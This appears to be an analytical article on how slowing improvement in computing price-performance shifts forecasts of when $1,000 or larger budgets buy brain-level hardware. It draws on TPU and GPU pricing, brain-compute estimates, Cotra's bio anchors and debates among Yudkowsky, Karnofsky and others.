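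Chip designers could restore the pace again if they kept finding improvements as large as the tensor core. Shortening the numbers chips use will not provide many more. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. If each halving doubles speed, those two would make chips at most four times faster, provided that networks still worked with such short numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such reductions can continue. They also criticise "Huang's law", a claim of very rapid GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, for treating speeds at different precisions as one trend.

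A forecaster can give AI hardware its own trend and still expect slow progress. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), a blog post that discussed AI Impacts' result soon after it appeared, recommended tracking increasingly specialised processors. It still projected that the cost of AI computing would fall only about tenfold per decade, partly on the view that shipments of AI chips would probably not grow faster than shipments of CPUs had.

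### Google's TPUs

Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do little except neural-network arithmetic, so they should clearly show the advantage of specialisation. In 2017 Google announced that its TPU ran trained networks 15 to 30 times as fast as contemporary GPUs and CPUs. The Register's *Revealed* (2017) reported an objection from Justin Johnson, a Stanford PhD student, that Google had compared the TPU with a GPU two generations old. Johnson calculated that the TPU was about 1.9 times as fast as Nvidia's newer P40 and 6.5 times as energy-efficient. Neither comparison includes a price. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* also states the TPU's main advantage, roughly 50-fold, per watt rather than per dollar.

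AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* calculates a TPU's price from Google's rental rate. Renting 180 trillion FLOPS at $6.50 an hour costs about $171,000 over an assumed life of three years, which gives 1.05 GFLOPS per dollar. The best GPUs delivered more than 30 GFLOPS per dollar. Google published the rental rate in February 2018, so AI Impacts must have added the comparison to its 2017 page later.

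A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, a version of that page, suspected that Google was counting 8-bit operations. The reader withdrew the objection after learning that only the first TPU was an 8-bit chip and that Google was renting out its successor, which was built for training. AI Impacts replied that it was still puzzled, since people seemed to consider TPUs much better than other hardware. It suggested that Google's rental price was high compared with its internal cost. This is plausible because renting cost much more than buying, which also makes it misleading to compare a rented TPU with a purchased GPU. AI Impacts also found the TPU more expensive than the cheapest rented computing, but it had no figure for what the chip cost Google.

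Epoch AI's 2026 analysis has the opposite bias. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and Epoch AI priced these chips at its estimates of what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but part of that gap is Nvidia's profit rather than better technology. Stronger competition could give buyers some of that profit through lower prices, which would be another one-time gain.

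Google has since begun selling TPUs to other companies, which makes a fairer comparison possible. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis estimated what it would cost an outside AI laboratory to run a model on TPUs it had bought. With each user receiving 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second, Google's Ironwood TPU cost about $0.181 per million tokens, compared with $0.222 for Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 for the B300. By these estimates, the specialised chip was 19 to 34 percent cheaper by 2026. At the pace of Epoch AI's trend, a saving of that size takes about six months to a year.

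### Memory and peak speed

SemiAnalysis's figures also show that peak speeds can be misleading. By Epoch AI's measure, which uses peak speed, the GB300 offers about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200. Yet in SemiAnalysis's comparison, the B300 cost 24 percent more per token than the B200, which belongs to the same generation as the GB200. The two comparisons are not exactly alike, because the chips are sold in different systems and SemiAnalysis included running costs.

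Chips often fall short of their peak speed because of memory. A chip can multiply numbers only as fast as they arrive from memory. When a language model generates text for a few users, the chip must fetch the model's parameters again for each token and does little arithmetic with each parameter. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed grew 32.5 percent a year faster than memory bandwidth, which compounds to a gap of about 160-fold over 18 years. Programs get the full benefit of faster arithmetic only if they can do much more with each number they fetch. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* also found that computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled about every four.

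Moravec did not expect this. He observed that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, because customers kept asking whether to spend the next dollar on speed or on memory. He thought the brain had the same ratio, with 100 million MIPS and 100 million megabytes. The B300 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and has 270 gigabytes of memory. If each operation counts as one instruction, it has 45 times the speed Moravec estimated for the brain and less than 0.3 percent of the memory. Price trends based on FLOPS measure only speed, which has improved faster than the rest of the machine.

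### Prices in 2026

Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, so it does not include the rise in AI chip rental prices in 2026. In September, the cloud company Nebius announced price increases from 1 October. According to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, the hourly price of an H100 rose 17 percent, from $3.85 to $4.50, and that of a B300 rose 21 percent, from $7.85 to $9.50. Nebius also raised the price of ordinary server memory by about 41 percent, which suggests that the year's shortage of memory chips was one cause of the increases.

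Other rental prices varied widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. By late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85. Rental rates respond quickly to shortages and do not establish how much purchase prices changed.

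At Nebius's October prices, a B300 cost 2.1 times as much to rent as an H100, a chip three years older. The B300 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second, so a customer using 8-bit numbers got only about 8 percent more computing per dollar from it. A customer whose model worked with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 has no circuits for, got more than three times as many operations per dollar from the B300. The B300 also has over three times as much memory as the standard H100, which a count of operations doesn't include.

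## How far does a slower trend move the forecast dates?

A slowdown delays brain parity only if computing still has to get cheaper before the budget can buy enough of it. The wait is the number of tenfold price drops still needed, multiplied by the time each one takes. Each drop takes four years at the old pace and 10 to 16 years at the pace AI Impacts reported in 2017, so the slowdown adds 6 to 12 years per drop.

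### What $1,000 buys

The best GPUs of 2017 cost about $0.03 per GFLOPS, so $1,000 bought about 3.3 × 10¹³ FLOPS. Grace (2015) converted Moravec's estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS, to 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS. The conversion used a rule that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers, in which MFLOPS (millions of FLOPS) equal 2.3 times MIPS to the power 0.89. By this conversion, $1,000 could already buy the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain in 2017, before the 2020s date he had given, so no later slowdown can delay that milestone.

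In 2017, $1,000 bought about 1/300 of the computing power Kurzweil had estimated for the brain, 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Closing that gap takes about 2.5 tenfold increases. At the old pace, $1,000 would buy that much in 2027. If each tenfold increase takes 10 to 16 years, the date moves to between 2042 and 2057, a delay of 15 to 30 years. By 2024, however, Kurzweil had lowered his estimate to 10¹⁴. The hardware of 2017 was only three times short of that figure, and even the slowest trend would reach it by 2025.

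Prices at the end of 2025 give a rough check. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second (operations times bits per number). At that rate, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, three times Moravec's converted figure and about a hundredth of Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. Even Google's TPU v6e, the most cost-effective chip in the data, fell short of 10¹⁶ by a factor of 44. These are peak speeds and the prices exclude the server, so a complete $1,000 machine would do less. Starting from the average, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ operations per second by about 2034 at the old pace, 2038 at the pace Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025, and 2046 to 2059 at the slower rates.

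The 2017 and 2025 figures are too different in kind to give a reliable trend. They differ by a factor of less than three, which would mean that a tenfold improvement takes about 19 years. But the 2017 figure is for the best-value GPUs on sale, while the 2025 figure averages everything that large buyers paid for, including Nvidia's high margins.

### The brain estimate and the budget

Two other inputs can move the date further than the price trend does. One is the brain's speed, for which AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* collects estimates from 10¹³·⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOPS. At 2015 prices, hardware to match them would have cost between $100,000 and $30 quadrillion. The high figures come from Sandberg and Bostrom, who estimated the computing needed to emulate a particular brain. They put it at 10¹⁸ FLOPS to simulate its neurons as a network of simple spiking units, 10²² to include the cells'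 detailed electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ to include their chemistry.

An AI need not copy a brain to match its abilities. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many operations per second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He also thought Moravec had left out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Moravec estimated 10⁹ instructions per second for the retina, but neural networks that predict its output use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOPS. Scaling those networks up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOPS. Carlsmith gave this estimate only limited weight, because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

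The dates below apply the formula to a $1,000 budget and 2017 prices.

| Operations per second needed | Tenfold every 4 years | Every 10 years | Every 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹³ (Moravec, converted) | Reached by 2017 | Reached by 2017 | Reached by 2017 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith, probably enough) | 2023 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2005) | 2027 | 2042 | 2057 |
| 10¹⁸ (Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network) | 2035 | 2062 | 2089 |
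| 10²¹ (Carlsmith, very probably enough) | 2047 | 2092 | 2137 |

The $1,000 budget doesn't follow from anything about the brain. Grace argued in 2015 that a computer able to replace a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth about $1 million, so somebody would build one long before the price fell to Moravec's threshold. At $1,000, an artificial brain working 40 hours a week over those three years would cost 16 cents an hour. Raising the budget a thousandfold, to $1 million, brings the forecast date forward by 12 years at the old pace of price decline and by 30 to 48 years at the slower one. In 2017, $1 million was enough to buy Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

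Grace also calculated the hourly cost of each brain estimate at 2015 prices. Moravec's came to $3 and Kurzweil's to $1,000, while the three emulation estimates came to $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion. If prices fell tenfold every four years, the emulations would compete with a person paid $100 an hour in 2027, 2043 and 2055. If each tenfold fall took 10 to 16 years instead, the first date would move to between 2045 and 2063 and the last to between 2115 and 2175. The slowdown therefore matters little if Moravec's estimate is right, because $3 is already below $100, but it adds 60 to 120 years to the forecast if AI requires a chemical simulation of the brain.

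Sandberg and Bostrom's own forecasts are just as sensitive to price. They forecast that a $1 million project could run the spiking network in 2019 if supercomputer trends continued, or in 2042 if the trend for ordinary computers continued. For the most detailed emulation, the dates were 2044 and 2087.

The gap is larger when the brain's capacity is measured by communication instead of arithmetic. *Costs of human-level hardware* also estimates that hardware matching the brain in traversed edges per second, a measure of communication, cost $200 million to $7 billion in 2015. Hardware bought for $1,000 that year was five to seven orders of magnitude short, compared with about two by Moravec's arithmetic estimate.

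AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) combined these uncertainties. It set the budget at $2.6 million, the cost of $100 an hour for three years, and took the brain's speed as 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, converted from the communication estimate. Parity then fell anywhere from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. Both ends of that range assume growth of 16 percent a year, the slowest rate considered. At the old rate of 78 percent, the later date would be only about 11 years away. AI Impacts settled on a 30 percent chance that parity had already happened, a 45 percent chance that it would happen between then and 2040, and a 25 percent chance of a later date. It had little confidence in these numbers, but even after allowing for the slowdown, it put the total chance of parity by 2040 at 75 percent.

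### Moravec's revision

Moravec had by then lengthened his own forecast. In *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), he put a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS, one ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain, and expected the gap to close in 20 or 30 years, between 2028 and 2038. In 1998 he had said before 2030. A 10,000-fold gain takes just over 13 doublings, so the new forecast implies a doubling every 18 to 27 months. If computing power had kept doubling every year, as Moravec said it did in the 1990s, the gap would have closed by about 2021.

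Moravec wrote that since 1990 "cost and size reductions have abated". Grace thought this was why his forecast was longer, and replied in 2015 that AI Impacts knew of no evidence of such a slowdown. But Moravec was probably referring to the price of researchers' machines, which stopped falling around 1990 while computing per dollar kept improving. Whatever his reason, the longer forecast looked more sensible after Grace (2017) reported the slowdown.

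### Training, spending and algorithms

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the price of the hardware needed to run a mind. A modern AI system must also be trained, which means running it a great many times. Carlsmith gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which trained on about five million games of Go.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built her 2020 forecast around this cost. She estimated how many operations it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI explains that she based this estimate on six comparisons with biology, then projected computing prices, the efficiency of algorithms and willingness to spend to find when someone could afford the training. She assumed that prices would halve every 2.5 years, or fall tenfold every 8.3, about half the pace of the four-year trend, so her forecast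 already included much of the slowdown. She also assumed that the largest training budget would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached 1 percent of GDP. Scott Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors* that the result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with later data and found that she had been close on computing prices and spending. Her large error was in expecting algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent. She had said she spent the least time on this input. John Crox put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, which moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to 2034. A higher estimate of how much AI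 research existing systems could already do moved it to about 2030.

Spending on training has grown much faster than computing power per dollar. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. It put the cost of training GPT-4 at $40 million, counting energy and hardware depreciation during training, while buying the hardware cost about $800 million. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a higher growth rate for training costs, 3.5 times a year. It also reports that the computing used for training has grown five times a year since 2020, while chips deliver only 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. On a logarithmic scale, rising spending contributes about three times as much to the growth in training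 computing as improving performance per dollar does.

Better algorithms add to this by reducing the number of operations a task requires. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the most cost-effective models, it fell by a factor of five to ten each year. To estimate how much of this came from algorithms, they used models with public weights, which anyone can run, so sellers have little room for high margins. They divided the price decline for these models by the decline in hardware prices and attributed the rest, about threefold a year, to algorithms. That was more than either hardware or competition contributed. However, the algorithms category also includes better training data and small models trained to imitate large ones, and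 20 months is a short period. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the newest models were becoming 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year, because they are larger and reason at greater length. The cost of running the best AI available is therefore moving away from Moravec's $1,000, even though a fixed level of ability is quickly getting cheaper.

With all three trends the waiting time becomes:

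years = log₁₀(gap) ÷ (p + s + a)

Here p, s and a are the factors of ten that prices, spending and algorithms add each year. If spending and algorithms stand still, this reduces to the earlier formula. For a 1,000-fold gap, with Epoch AI's growth in training costs and algorithms improving threefold a year, the waiting times in years are:

| Trends included | Prices fall tenfold every 4 years | Every 10 years | Every 16 years |
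|---|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 12 | 30 | 48 |
| Prices and spending | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Prices, spending and algorithms | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

At a fixed budget the slowdown adds 18 to 36 years. When spending grows this fast, it adds about one.

Spending can't keep growing at that rate for long. Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and three more years of that would take it from about $40 billion a year to $2.6 trillion. Part of the growth in training computation also comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their practical limit of about nine months around 2027. A case study of Anthropic from August 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, judged financing unlikely to stop the growth in the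 near term. But when budgets level off, the price of computing will matter much more than it does now.

### Does parity bring AI?

These dates refer only to when $1,000 buys enough hardware to match the brain. By Moravec's estimate, that had happened by 2017, but human-level AI did not follow. Grace had pointed out in 2015 that if his number was correct and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". AI Impacts took the possibility that parity had passed uneventfully as some evidence against hardware being so important. The evidence is weak, because anyone who thinks the brain needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS can answer that $1,000 parity is still decades away.

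Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole method. He argued that the arrival of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph the first but know almost nothing about the other two. As knowledge grows, the hardware requirement falls, and AI becomes possible when the growing supply of hardware meets it. He saw no reason for this to happen at the brain's level of computing power, which is a single point produced by evolution. He compared the method to noting that the brain runs on 20 watts and predicting AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

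Yudkowsky's essay, an imagined dialogue, has Moravec predicting strong AI for about 2010, and several readers objected in the comments. Paul Christiano quoted *Mind Children*, where Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 computer would have it by 2030. The writer gwern argued that Moravec expected serious research to start only once cheap hardware was available. On that reading, a slowdown does delay AI, but the length of the delay depends on how long the research takes.

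In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended brain-based estimates as a way to set a rough latest date for human-level AI. He argued that once a project can afford to train a brain-sized system by brute force, somebody will probably have succeeded that way or found a cheaper one. A slower price trend makes that date later, but it does not show that AI will actually take that long. Karnofsky also thought Moravec's forecast looked impressive beside the usual view in 1988 that human-level AI was nowhere near.

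The bound holds only if brute force works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He expected systems built like GPT-3 to stop improving at a level not far above GPT-3's, even with far more computing power. Alexander found in a 2026 review that progress had mostly continued to follow computing power predictably, with no new paradigm needed. This supports Karnofsky's view and also means that the price of computing matters for AI.

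How much of past progress came from hardware depends on how one measures it. In the same comments, Carl Shulman argued that hardware deserves the most attention because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy replied that a constant number of researchers still produces better algorithms every year. In chess, according to Christiano, modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. But no realistic amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015, so software mattered more by that test.

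The largest AI data centre now far exceeds most estimates of the brain's computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so the total is about 1.5 × 10²¹. That is 150,000 times Kurzweil's estimate for one brain, and more than the amount Carlsmith thought very likely to be enough to match one. Yet when Epoch AI tested six models in November 2026 on tasks from its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for employees, including the two that lead its capabilities index.
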